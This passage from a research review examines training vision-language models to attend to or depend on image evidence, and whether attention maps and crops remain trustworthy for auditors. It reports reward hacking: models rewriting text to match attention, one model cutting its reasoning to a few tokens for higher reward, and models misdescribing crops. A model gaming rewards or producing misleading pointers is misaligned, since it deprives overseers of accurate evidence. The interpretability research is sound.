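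Let p(G) be a head's attention on the evidence and p(B) its attention on an equally large area of background. The researchers measure the head's preference for the evidence as

preference = p(G) / (p(G) + p(B))

A preference of 0.5 means attention is evenly split. In the untrained model, the preference averaged about 0.75 at fact tokens and 0.50 at the final answer, which the model derives from facts it has already stated. LHA therefore does not supervise attention at the final answer, except in a model that answers without reasoning.

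The loss for one head at one fact token uses the log-odds *s*:

s = log (p(G) / p(B))

loss = −log (1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)) = −log (preference)

Suppose a head gives 0.03 of its attention to the kite and 0.01 to the background patches. The log-odds are log 3 ≈ 1.10, the preference is 0.75, and the loss is 0.29. If training doubles the attention on the kite to 0.06, the preference rises to 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15. If the attention on both areas doubles, the log-odds, preference and loss stay the same.

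The loss thus depends on how a head distributes its attention within the image, not on how much attention it gives the image overall. The researchers chose this because accuracy stayed at about 74% when they raised the amount of attention that the localization heads gave to the whole image. But with this loss, a head could have a high preference while giving almost all its attention to text.

### Two phases of training

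The first phase is supervised fine-tuning on 65 of the model's own correct responses, only 15 of which contain usable fact tokens (44 tokens in all). The ordinary loss trains the model to reproduce the responses, and the attention loss pushes the ten heads to attend to the evidence. The attention loss changes only how the heads form their queries, while the ordinary loss can change all the attention matrices in the three layers that contain the heads.

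The second phase is reinforcement learning, which can change every parameter of the model. The model writes eight responses to each question, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The attention loss applies to the fact tokens of the correct responses.

The researchers tried two versions of reinforcement learning, with different questions and learning rates. The table shows how accuracy depends on where they used the attention loss.

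| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.1 |
| Without attention loss | None | 74.7 |
| With attention loss | None | 76.1 |
| Without attention loss | Version 1, without attention loss | 74.4 |
| With attention loss | Version 1, without attention loss | 76.1 |
| With attention loss | Version 2, without attention loss | 75.7 |
| With attention loss | Version 2, with attention loss (full LHA) | 76.6 |

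The evidence is stronger for the first phase. After identical reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned with the attention loss scored 1.8 points higher than the one fine-tuned without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 2.9. Using the attention loss in the second phase added 0.9 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.2, so it may have added nothing. Because the model samples its responses, two runs of the same model typically differ by about 1.1 points. The researchers also trained each version of the second phase only once.

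The change in attention is clearer. During the second phase, the ten heads' preference for the evidence rose from 0.76 to 0.86 on a fixed set of responses. Without the attention loss, it stayed at 0.76, so rewarding correct answers alone did not increase it.

The improvement also carried over to V\*, which the researchers had not used for training. At words naming objects, the preference for V\*'s evidence boxes was 0.895 after LHA and 0.842 when the second phase omitted the attention loss. The share of the heads' visual attention inside those boxes rose from 7.6% to 12.6%. The heads had evidently learned something general about finding what the text describes.

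However, accuracy and attention did not improve together. Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first phase, which may have hardly changed the heads' preference. That preference was about 0.75 before training, measured on a different set of responses, and 0.76 after the first phase. The second phase raised it by 0.10 and had an uncertain effect on accuracy. If attention to the right place were the main reason for the better answers, we would expect the second phase to have helped more.

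Training a control model towards the wrong regions, as Shrestha and colleagues did for HINT, would have made the result in *Look at Where You Think* easier to interpret. The paper's comparisons remove the attention loss, so they can't separate the effect of correct regions from the effect of having any such loss.

The second is disabling the heads again after training. The appendix lists every evaluation of Qwen3.5-4B in its reasoning mode, and the only models with disabled heads are copies of the untrained model. The tests that masked the evidence or kept only its tokens also used models without LHA training. LHA has therefore been shown to put more attention on the evidence, but not to make the model rely more on that evidence.

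### Rewarding agreement between attention and text

LHA and EASE need annotated boxes. Berger and colleagues take their target regions from what the model writes. Their method, Self-Saliency, picks out the steps in a response that describe the image, and a separate model draws boxes around the objects mentioned. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for attending to those boxes while it writes. The score for one step is

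φ = (average attention on a patch inside the boxes) / (highest attention on any patch)

If the patches inside the boxes receive an average attention of 0.02 and a corner of the image receives 0.10, the score is 0.2. The model can raise it to 0.4 by doubling its attention to the object or by halving its attention to the corner. It can also raise the score by writing about something else that already receives more of its attention.

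The researchers measured attention in heads 28 and 31 of layer 22 in Qwen3-VL-8B. They chose these heads because high scores in them correlated with correct answers. They did not base the choice on tests of whether the model needed these heads.

Self-Saliency averaged 64.3 over 25 benchmarks, and the same training without the attention reward averaged 63.5. Rewarding attention to a rectangle in the centre of the image gave 63.4, and rewarding attention to objects from the question gave 63.3. So the choice of region seems to matter, although the gain is small and uneven. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models report things that aren't in the image, Self-Saliency scored 55.7, compared with 57.1 without the attention reward and 63.2 for the original model.

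Berger and colleagues tested the model on 100 new examples before and after reinforcement learning. After training, its responses were shorter, averaging 150 tokens instead of 230, and referred to larger regions of the image. These changes could have raised the score without any change in attention, so the researchers also gave both versions of the model the same 200 responses and measured how much of their visual attention fell inside the boxes.

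| Attention inside the boxes, same text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewarded heads | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| All heads in layer 22 | 0.612 | 0.621 |

The share in the two rewarded heads did not change. The average over the layer rose by less than one percentage point, though the increase was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that training mainly changed the model's text to fit its existing attention patterns.

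The two heads moved some attention away from the corners, which attract it regardless of the question, but most of that attention went to the rest of the image's border. This can raise the score by lowering the maximum, even if the share of attention on the described objects stays the same.

After this training, the text agreed more closely with the attention map, mostly because the model had learned to describe the regions that the two rewarded heads already attended to. An auditor who saw the closer agreement might conclude instead that attention had shifted to match the text. The training might still be useful if those heads supplied the information behind the answer. When Gandikota and Bau altered this model's activations one layer at a time, layer 22 had the strongest effect on which part of the image the model described. That makes layer 22 a reasonable choice, but it doesn't establish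 the role of these two heads.

### What agreement is worth after training

When an attention head learns to find objects without being rewarded for it, the most likely reason is that finding them helped the model predict text. Once developers reward the head directly for finding objects, it may do so only because of that reward, so its attention to an object is weaker evidence of what the model uses.

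Suppose an auditor thinks a classifier is equally likely to rely on the train or on the rails. Without attention training, perhaps 80% of models that rely on the train would attend to it, as would 30% of models that rely on the rails. Seeing attention on the train then raises the probability that the model relies on it from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. Attention training might raise those two rates to 90% and 75%. The same attention map would then raise the probability to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.75), or 55%, because most models that rely on the rails would also attend to the train.

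Testing on new images doesn't solve this problem. LHA's success on V\* shows that the heads learned a general skill, but a model with that skill can still take its answer from elsewhere. Heo and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by training classifiers to give misleading maps while keeping nearly all their accuracy. Developers who supervise attention want the opposite result, but their loss also acts on the map and doesn't require the answer to depend on it.

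The best counterargument is that the effect of supervision depends on which heads developers supervise. If the model's answer depends on a head's output, moving that head's attention towards the train should bring more information from the train's tokens into the computation of the answer. Supervising a head that doesn't affect the answer would improve only the attention map. A loss on a layer's average attention doesn't distinguish these cases, because unimportant heads can raise the average as much as important ones.

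This makes LHA's approach more promising for an auditor than supervising a layer's average or an added token. The heads it supervises include four that the untrained model needed as a group, and in the first phase its attention loss can't change how later layers use them. The argument is weaker for the second phase, when every parameter can change and later layers could learn to get their information from other heads. The researchers also didn't test the other six supervised heads separately as a group.

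Choosing a few heads doesn't always give the best accuracy either. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki applied KLAL to only five heads, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted 64.8% of the line crossings correctly, compared with 70.2% when they supervised the average of every layer. They chose those heads based on the heads' attention, without checking whether the model relied on them, so this isn't a direct test of LHA's reasoning.

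EASE is the best evidence that supervision can strengthen the link between a pointer and the model's answer. It supervised a layer's average attention, and the model still became more sensitive to losing that layer's attention to the evidence. This is a single set of tests, but it shows that training a pointer doesn't necessarily disconnect it from the answer. A similar check for LHA would disable the ten heads in the trained model and in one trained identically but without the attention loss. A larger drop in performance in the LHA model would suggest that it had come to rely on those heads more, while a smaller drop would mean that it had come to rely on them less even though their maps had improved.

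## Training models to depend on the evidence region

An attention loss rewards a model for attending to the evidence, but the model may still base its answer on something else. Developers can instead hide the evidence region, measure how much the model's support for its answer drops, and reward larger drops. This reward is calculated from the model's output without using attention maps.

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) introduced PAPO, an early version of this training that masks a large share of the image patches, such as 60%, and rewards the model if its predictions change. A model that recognizes trains by their rails could earn this reward and still rely on the rails, because masking them would also change its predictions. The reward also has no upper limit, and the paper warns that a model may exploit it until performance collapses.

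### How Evidence-RL scores an answer

*Evidence-RL* (2026) hides one region at a time and compares the effect with that of hiding control regions. During reinforcement learning, it scores each sampled answer in six steps:

1. It takes the box around an object, usually from COCO's annotations, as the evidence region.
2. It picks three control regions of the same area that barely overlap the evidence region.
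3. It hides each region in turn by replacing its visual tokens with the mean of neighbouring tokens. This happens after the vision encoder has processed the image.
4. For each hidden region *r*, it measures the drop in log-likelihood, s(r) = log P(answer | image) − log P(answer | image with *r* hidden).
5. It converts the drops into a margin between −1 and 1, m = tanh[(s(evidence) − mean of control drops) / (standard deviation of control drops + ε)], where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
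6. It computes the reward, R = C × ½(1 + tanh(m / 0.2)) + 0.1m, where *C* is the score for correctness.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80, and hiding the three controls produces drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These drops have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how the result depends on the evidence region.

| Probability with evidence hidden | Drop | Margin | Share of correctness score kept |
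|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.15 | −0.46 | 1% |
| 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 99% |
| 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 100% |

The reward rises from nearly zero to nearly its maximum as the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.62, and a further fall to 0.20 adds very little. It therefore encourages a model to depend on the evidence region slightly more than on the controls, but does little to encourage heavy dependence. With only three controls, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so chance can determine whether an answer earns a high or low reward.

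The box marks an object, which may not be the evidence needed to answer the question. If the question is whether a railway line is electric and the box surrounds the train, the reward penalizes a model for correctly using the overhead wires. In a check on 500 counting questions, hiding the boxed region hurt the answer more than hiding the control regions did in 63.4% of cases. For questions about whether an object was present, the figure was 55.0%. With blank images, the figures fell to 40.4% and 44.8%, so the signal comes from the image, but it is noisy.

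### What the reward did for accuracy

*Evidence-RL* raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on nine benchmarks from 61.2 to 67.1. The best earlier reinforcement learning method in the comparison reached 64.0, but it used different training data.

A more informative comparison used Qwen3.5-9B, with the same 15,314 examples and number of training steps for both rewards. The model averaged 61.2 when rewarded only for correctness and 73.8 with the evidence reward, compared with 62.5 before this training.

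Correctness-only training left the model below the untrained one on five of the nine benchmarks, and these drops account for about 7.4 points of the 12.6-point gap. The largest drop was on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, where the score fell from 66.2 to 36.0. On VLMsAreBlind, which tests basic perception of shapes and lines, correctness-only training raised the score from 46.4 to 72.9, and the evidence reward added only 0.2 points. The model trained with the evidence reward beat the untrained model on every benchmark, but its lead over the correctness-only model partly reflects how well the reward prevented other skills from deteriorating.

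One reason it might do so is that rewarding only correct answers often gives the model nothing to learn from, because if every sampled response to a question is correct, they all earn the same reward. On counting questions, the evidence reward differed between responses with the same final answer in 90% of the groups of sampled responses. But any reward that varies within a group could have some of this effect, whether or not it tracks the evidence.

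Training with a randomly placed evidence region would help to separate these explanations, as it did for HINT. *Evidence-RL* used random object boxes only to test the margin itself, and they lowered its average from 0.268 to 0.015. This shows that the margin depends on the choice of region, but it does not show whether the gain in accuracy also depends on it.

Models can also exploit a reward for dependence. In one variant, the researchers averaged the margin over the whole reasoning text instead of scoring only the final answer. The model earned higher rewards in training by leaving out words with low margins. On counting questions, its reasoning averaged 3.6 tokens, such as "The beds", compared with 49.3 in the standard version. Its average benchmark score was also slightly lower.

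### Whether dependence increased

*Evidence-RL* does not report whether hiding the evidence hurts the model more after training than before. It does describe some suggestive cases. In one, given a question about the mass of a cement truck and a blank image, the untrained model chose the sensible answer, while the trained model replied that it couldn't tell from the image. A few such examples do not establish how much the model's dependence on evidence changed overall.

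Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, came closer to measuring this. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a similar reward, based on how much the model's predictions change when noise is mixed into the evidence box. They then tested it on pairs of images that differ in one detail, so that the same question has a different correct answer for each. Among pairs where the model got at least one answer right, the collapse rate is the share where it gave the same answer for both images, so a lower rate is better.

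| What differs between the images | Untrained (%) | Correctness reward (%) | Evidence reward added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 45.2 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Colour, value or other attribute | 61.2 | 50.4 | 45.3 |
| Position or orientation | 53.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| Visible rule, such as a mirror's axis | 35.2 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Mean of the four | 48.8 | 44.1 | 42.6 |

The test changes the evidence instead of masking it, so a model can't do well merely by reacting to a mask, which makes the small size of the improvement important. Rewarding correctness lowered the mean collapse rate by 4.7 points, and the evidence reward lowered it by another 1.5. With only one training run per method, the 1.5-point difference could be chance. The clearest improvement was on attributes, where a box can cover all the evidence. The reward didn't help with rules that connect several objects, possibly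 because a box around an object doesn't cover such a rule.

Other models do far better on this test. GPT-5.5's collapse rate was between 3.7% and 7.8% in every category. Whatever produced these low rates had a much larger effect than this reward had on the smaller model.

The second training stage of *Faithful-MR1* masks the evidence to find which words in a response depend on it. A correct response then earns an extra reward if the model's attention to the image is more than twice as high at those words as at the other words. This reward counts attention to the whole image, so a model could earn it while attending to the wrong part.

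### Region labels from two judge models

Tests of dependence can also supply the region labels that other training methods need. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, label the regions that affect the answers of two VLMs, which they call judges:

1. A segmentation model proposes regions, about seven per image.
2. An image generator paints over one region. A judge supplies the instructions, listing what should and shouldn't appear there to make the correct answer false.
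3. The judge answers the question several times, and the fall in the share of correct answers becomes the region's score.
4. The region with the highest score joins the mask. The search continues with that region painted over until no other region lowers the judge's support enough.
5. The method keeps only the area that both judges' masks share, then paints over it to check that both judges still lose support for the correct answer.

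This produced 2,019 labels from 5,000 questions in NaturalBench, a benchmark of image questions that are easy for people and hard for models. Jojic and colleagues then used the labels in three existing training routines. Attention steering trains the answer token's attention to match the region. Latent visual reasoning trains the model to reconstruct the region's visual tokens as an intermediate step. Visual CoT trains the model to predict a box, then crops the image to that box before the model answers.

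The table compares their labels with boxes from three other models. The last three columns give the change in NaturalBench accuracy, in percentage points, relative to training on answers alone. The IoU column shows how well each source matched regions that people marked for 50 questions.

| Source of labels | IoU with human regions | Attention steering | Latent visual reasoning | Visual CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
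| VisCoT model | 0.20 | −1.49 | −3.91 | −1.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.38 | −1.31 | −3.81 | −1.62 |
| Molmo2 | 0.63 | +0.69 | −1.50 | +1.03 |
| Two judges | 0.74 | +3.47 | +0.17 | +1.14 |

The judges' labels did best in all three routines and improved accuracy by 0.1 to 2.5 points on three other benchmarks. The other sources often made the model worse, so the choice of region matters.

In every routine, the sources rank in the same order by accuracy as by overlap with human-marked regions. The labels may therefore have helped because they located the evidence better, rather than because they marked what the judges depended on. However, the 50 questions favour the judges' method because it had found a region for all of them.

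A region that matters to the judges also may not matter to the model trained on it. Gemma 3 4B, which is from a different model family than the judges, improved from 74.3% to 77.8% when attention steering with these labels was added to training on answers. The labels are evidently useful outside the judges' family, but Jojic and colleagues did not test whether any model depended more on the labelled regions after training.

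Using two judges removes errors that only one of them makes, but not shortcuts they share, which are a serious concern because both judges are Qwen models. If both recognized trains by the rails, the method could label the rails as evidence and train another model to attend to them.

The method can also mark regions that neither judge used. Its image generator adds content meant to make the correct answer false, so a region can score highly because of what the generator added there rather than what it removed. On counting questions, the method sometimes labels the background, since painting extra objects there changes the count. For a question about whether an object casts a shadow, it may label the object but omit the shadow.

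### What each way of hiding a region adds

All of these methods remove part of an image, and every way of doing so can change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

Blacking out part of an image also adds new shapes to it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 became more likely to give answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with what the image showed. Explanations based on blacking out squares were no better than random ones at finding regions that changed the network's answer. A vision transformer largely avoided the problem when the researchers deleted the patches' tokens before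 processing instead of painting the patches black.

The shape of the hidden area also matters, because an exact outline leaves a silhouette and a rectangle may cover neighbouring objects. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) hides the rectangle but leaves the outlines of other objects visible.

Blurring avoids a solid black patch, but a blurred train may still look like a train. Blurring can also leave a visible edge, which *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reduces by widening each mask by four pixels. When its detector finds no suitable region, the method alters the whole image, which happened for about 19% of the examples from HallusionBench. Results for those examples don't show whether a model depends on a particular region.

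Inpainting uses an image generator to fill the removed region with realistic content, which may be a new object. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026), a captioning model described "a blue and white plane" in the original photograph and "a blue truck with a tail" after inpainting. So a changed answer may mean that the model correctly described the new content. The change still shows that the model responds to the region, but its size depends on what the generator painted.

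Mean replacement changes the visual tokens directly instead of painting over the image. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), which uses the mean of all the image's tokens, argues that this keeps the model's activations within their normal range. In *Evidence-RL*, mean replacement discriminated slightly better (AUROC 0.669) than zeros (0.641) or random noise (0.629). However, tokens outside the region may still contain information about the hidden object, and so may the mean of neighbouring tokens. A small drop therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't need the object.

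The choice of removal method sometimes makes little difference. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compared images with and without their written text to find the internal signal that a VLM uses for reading. Suppressing that signal lowered reading performance by 69.6 and 67.8 points when the text was removed with two inpainting models, and by 64.2 points when it was blurred. Suppressing a signal found by painting over random areas of similar size and shape had almost no effect. Agreement between several methods is good evidence that the missing content caused the effect.

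Control regions similarly protect against damage that any edit would cause, but not against artefacts specific to the evidence region, such as a train-shaped silhouette. This limitation matters more after training, because a model rewarded whenever hiding an object lowers its confidence could learn to become less confident when it detects a flat patch where an object should be. A test that uses the same kind of patch would then exaggerate how much the model depends on the object.

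### Answers from relevant or irrelevant objects alone

A drop in probability shows that a region contributed to the answer, but not that the region was enough to support it. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, test both. They ask a model the same question with all the objects in an image, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. The model passes on a question if

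answer(all) = answer(relevant only) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant only)

For example, a model might answer "train" when it receives every object and when it receives only the train. It fails if it also answers "train" when the train is missing and the rails remain, because the rails were enough to produce that answer. A model that ignores the image also fails, because its answer never changes.

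Older measures average the two effects separately, so a model can score moderately well on both without ever passing both tests on the same question. Suppose a model ignores the image on half of the questions and needs the irrelevant objects on the other half. With only the relevant objects visible, it keeps its answer on the first half. With only the irrelevant objects visible, it may change its answer, but only on the second half.

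Reich and colleagues applied the measure to models that receive a list of detected objects. The table shows the results for GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. UpDn is a standard attention-based model.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Questions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 55.5 | 25.4 |
| UpDn trained with HINT | 55.6 | 26.0 |
| UpDn trained with VisFIS | 57.1 | 32.6 |
| OSCAR+ | 70.5 | 26.4 |
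| VLR, which reasons with explicit symbols | 57.3 | 36.2 |

OSCAR+ was by far the most accurate of these models, but its pass rate was barely higher than UpDn's. HINT made almost no difference. VisFIS, which combines several objectives meant to make a model right for the right reasons, raised the pass rate by 7.1 points. The model's accuracy with only relevant objects rose from 58.5% to 63.7%, while its accuracy with only irrelevant objects fell from 44.3% to 43.3%. VisFIS therefore seems to have improved the model's use of relevant objects more than it reduced the model's ability to answer without them.

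The measure relies on complete annotations. If a question about a football shirt has only one player marked as relevant, the "irrelevant" set may contain teammates in the same shirt. A model that used the right evidence would then fail. The measure is also harder to apply to a modern VLM, because deleting an object's tokens may leave information about the object in the remaining tokens.

### Dependence without a pointer

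Rewarding a model for depending on the evidence region could make its answers rest more on acceptable evidence, which is arguably more useful for oversight than a better map. There is still little direct evidence that it does so, and the reward does nothing to reveal what the model relies on. A model trained with *Evidence-RL* gives an ordinary answer, and its attention may be no easier to interpret than before.

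None of the studies that reward dependence tested both whether training made the model rely more on the evidence and whether a pointer showed that reliance. Hu and colleagues' tests of EASE came closest, though they approached the question from the other direction.

Reich and colleagues compared pointers with dependence in UpDn without training it to depend on the evidence. Attention was a useful sign of dependence in this model, while Grad-CAM was almost useless. The attention ranking matched the relevant objects 60.9% of the time on questions the model passed and 26.6% of the time on questions it failed. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 10.4% and 8.5%.

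A pointer for a newer model needs its own test. *AnswerMap* (2026) tested a map derived from the probabilities of a model's answers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, deleting the marked region broke 51.1% of answers to questions about text in images, compared with 9.4% for a random region of the same size. Running this test on a model before and after dependence training would show whether the pointer still marks what the model uses.

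## Boxes and crops that models cite while reasoning

Many VLMs now cite evidence in their output as they reason, by writing the coordinates of a box or requesting an enlarged crop of part of the image. Auditors can see these citations without reading the model's activations, attention or gradients, as they must to get an internal pointer.

### How a box or a crop reaches the answer

If a model writes "the train at [120, 80, 460, 210]", the four numbers become text in its context, and the model can attend to them as it writes later words. The numbers add no visual information, and the model can answer without using the image patches inside the box.

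A crop takes more steps:

1. The model writes some reasoning and the coordinates of a region.
2. A program outside the model cuts that region out of the original image and enlarges it.
3. The vision encoder turns the crop into new visual tokens, and the program adds them to the context.
4. The model continues reasoning, then requests another crop or answers.

The system in *VGR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) stores visual tokens from a detailed version of the image. When the model writes a region's coordinates, the system copies that region's tokens into the context instead of encoding the region again.

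In both designs, the model draws its answer from

P(answer | question, whole image, reasoning text, crops)

A crop adds information without removing any. Suppose a model makes a crop of a locomotive and then answers "train". The tokens for the rails are still in its context, and it may have computed the answer before making the crop.

Crops can still improve accuracy. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, gave VLMs the whole image and a crop of the annotated evidence. On V\*, two Qwen models scored 79% to 84% from the full-resolution image alone, and the crop added 11 to 15 points even though it contained no new pixels. But the models could already answer about four in five questions without the crop, and it might make no difference on those.

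### Swapping the crop

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether crops affect answers in DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models trained with reinforcement learning to request crops. They replaced the crops with regions that barely overlapped the originals (IoU below 0.1) and left the reasoning text unchanged. For comparison, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text.

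They also used GPT-4o to judge the original crops. Relevance is the share of responses whose crops support the model's answer. Sufficiency is the share for which GPT-4o can answer correctly from the crops alone. The table gives the results on V\*, including results for a model trained with SCCM, the researchers' own method.

| Model | Accuracy change, wrong crops (points) | Accuracy change, wrong text (points) | Relevance (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
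|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 | −13.1 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 | −8.2 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| SCCM | −3.7 | −17.8 | 61.3 | 75.9 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, wrong crops had no statistically significant effect on V\* or on HR-Bench, another benchmark of large images. The researchers conclude that these models largely ignore what they crop.

The test may understate the crops' influence because the unchanged text can include the model's descriptions of the original crops. If the model read a colour from a crop, for example, the text may still state it. The comparison with text is also uneven, because an inserted mistake gives the model a false statement to follow, while a misplaced crop only removes evidence.

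In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of leftover text by replacing only the first crop and letting the model write its next step afresh. The new crop either showed the object the question was about or came from a random place without it. They then checked whether the model said the object was visible. FaithTwI is their own model.

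| Model | Denied a visible object (%) | Reported an absent object (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |

Whatever the crop showed, DeepEyes almost always reported the object as present and CodeV usually reported it as absent, even though CodeV's training rewards zooming into the right region. DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV requested crops for more than 94% of questions, but being able to crop raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it.

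This is strong evidence that the models' written remarks about crops are unreliable. It is weaker evidence about how they reach their answers, since a model could describe a crop correctly and still answer from the whole image.

### Training models to request better crops

Liu, Pan and colleagues blame the training rewards, which encourage a model to include crops without checking what they show. Zhao and colleagues blame the training questions. A model that can answer these from the whole image earns its reward even if it misreads the crop. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy on V\* without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it reported absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%.

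SCCM changes the reward to

R = correctness + format + α × sufficiency × (average crop size / crop size)

Sufficiency is 1 if another VLM can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise. Crop size is the number of visual tokens in a response's crops, and the size ratio is the average crop size across all sampled responses to the same question divided by the response's own crop size. If three responses use 200, 400 and 600 tokens, their size ratios are 2, 1 and 0.67. The smallest crop gets the highest reward unless it misses the evidence, which makes this part of its reward zero. Without the size ratio, crops grew until some covered the entire image, which is sufficient for answering but doesn't show where the evidence is.

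SCCM clearly improved what the crops contained but had a smaller effect on how much the model relied on them. Wrong crops lowered the SCCM model's accuracy on V\* by a significant 3.7 points, but the average drops of 0.6 and 1.7 points on the two HR-Bench sets were not significant. On V\*, wrong text had more than twice the effect it had on Pixel-Reasoner, the baseline. These results fit the reward, which depends on whether another model could answer from the crops and doesn't require the trained model to do so.

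Zhao and colleagues select training questions for which a correct crop helps:

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy from the whole image ≥ δ

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time from the whole image and 90% of the time with the crop. The question stays in training because the crop adds 50 points. If the model later reaches 85% from the whole image, the gain shrinks to 5 points and the question may drop out. Another reward favours answering without a crop when the model can do so reliably. FaithTwI scored 90.1% on V\*, compared with 78.5% for the model it started from. This approach encourages a model to use its crops, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer depends on one.

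Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, reward the placement of crops directly. Their method, Visual Rationale Learning (ViRL), compares each crop with an annotated box. If *u* is their IoU and *h* a threshold, the crop earns

r = B × sign(u − h) + η × ⌊max(0, u − h) / Δ⌋

where *B* is a base reward, and the second term adds η for each full step of Δ above the threshold. With *B* = 1, *h* = 0.4, η = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1, a crop with an IoU of 0.3 earns −1 and one with an IoU of 0.65 earns 1.4. ViRL also gives badly placed crops less credit when the final answer is right and more blame when it is wrong.

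On V\*, DeepEyes answered 89.1% of questions correctly, but only 57% of its crops hit the evidence. ViRL answered 90.4% correctly, and 87.3% of its crops hit the evidence. Without the placement reward, the model stopped requesting crops and still answered 87.6% correctly. The whole image was evidently enough for most questions, so ViRL may not have needed many of its well-placed crops. As with attention rewards, better placement doesn't show that a model relies more on the evidence it points to. CodeV shows that a model can learn to zoom into the right region without learning to read it.

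### Pointing with learned tokens

Ordinary coordinates have no built-in connection to the visual tokens they describe. Hodemon, Chaouch and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens*, try to create one. Their model, Composer, divides an image into 256 patches and places a learned label, called a proxy token, before each patch's visual token:

label 1, patch 1, label 2, patch 2, …, label 256, patch 256, question

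To cite an object that covers six patches, the model writes the six patch labels. When it later attends to those labels, it can find the matching patches more directly than it could from four box coordinates.

Composer and an otherwise identical model that writes coordinates had similar answer accuracy. The regions Composer cited had an average IoU of 57.9%, compared with 55.2% for the other model, and 15.4% of them were nearly exact (an IoU of at least 0.95), compared with 6.4%. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, Composer's share was only 1.6 points higher.

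Hodemon and colleagues also report that when Composer followed the expected sequence of reasoning steps, it answered correctly 76% of the time, and when it didn't, it answered wrongly 76% of the time. This is a correlation, though they call it a causal link, since an easy question makes both the steps and the answer more likely to be right. To test for dependence, they would have to change the cited labels, or hide the patches those labels name, and see whether the answer changes. The labels make this test convenient, but the architecture still lets the model answer from any patch.

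### When the system finds another region

Some systems leave the choice of region to a separate tool. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, built an agent that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a finding such as an enlarged heart. The agent can call a tool that returns a score and, in some cases, a region. It then updates its estimate:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × tool's score

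The researchers first tested the tool alone. When they masked the region it had predicted, its score did not fall, because the tool moved to the next strongest region and returned nearly the same score. Masking the region that doctors had marked lowered the score by 0.133, compared with 0.084 for a random region. A necessity test can therefore miss real reliance on a region if the system can switch to another region after masking.

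Huang and colleagues then masked the region the agent had used in each of the 77 cases where it had adopted the tool's evidence, and ran the agent again. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose from 0.441 to 0.470, which means its predictions got worse. They conclude that the region was a causal part of the agent's decision.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper reports no random mask for these 77 cases, so general damage to the image could explain the rise. Even before masking, the agent's predictions in these cases were worse than always answering 50%, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. The paper also describes the evidence source in this version of the agent as non-visual, so it is unclear how the region entered the update.

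### Citations in documents

Written pointers are useful in documents because readers often want to check the passage behind an answer. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF files that averaged 41 pages. Each model had to answer and draw boxes around the paragraphs, tables or figures that supported its answer. To pass the strict test, the answer needed a grade of at least 4 out of 5 from another model. The citations also had to either earn a similar grade for relevance or cover at least 60% of the crucial evidence.

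GPT-5.4's answers averaged 87.1 out of 100, but only 59.0% of its responses passed. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest pass rate, 76.0%, with an average grade of 86.1. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, averaged 72.3 and passed 22.5% of the time.

In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) of Aalto University directly measured how often models answered correctly without citing adequate evidence. They tested six open models on 719 of the CiteVQA questions and compared two ways of citing. The model either wrote coordinates or copied out a supporting quote, which separate software matched to a block of the document. "Evidence found" is the share of crucial elements that a citation matched with an IoU of at least 0.5.

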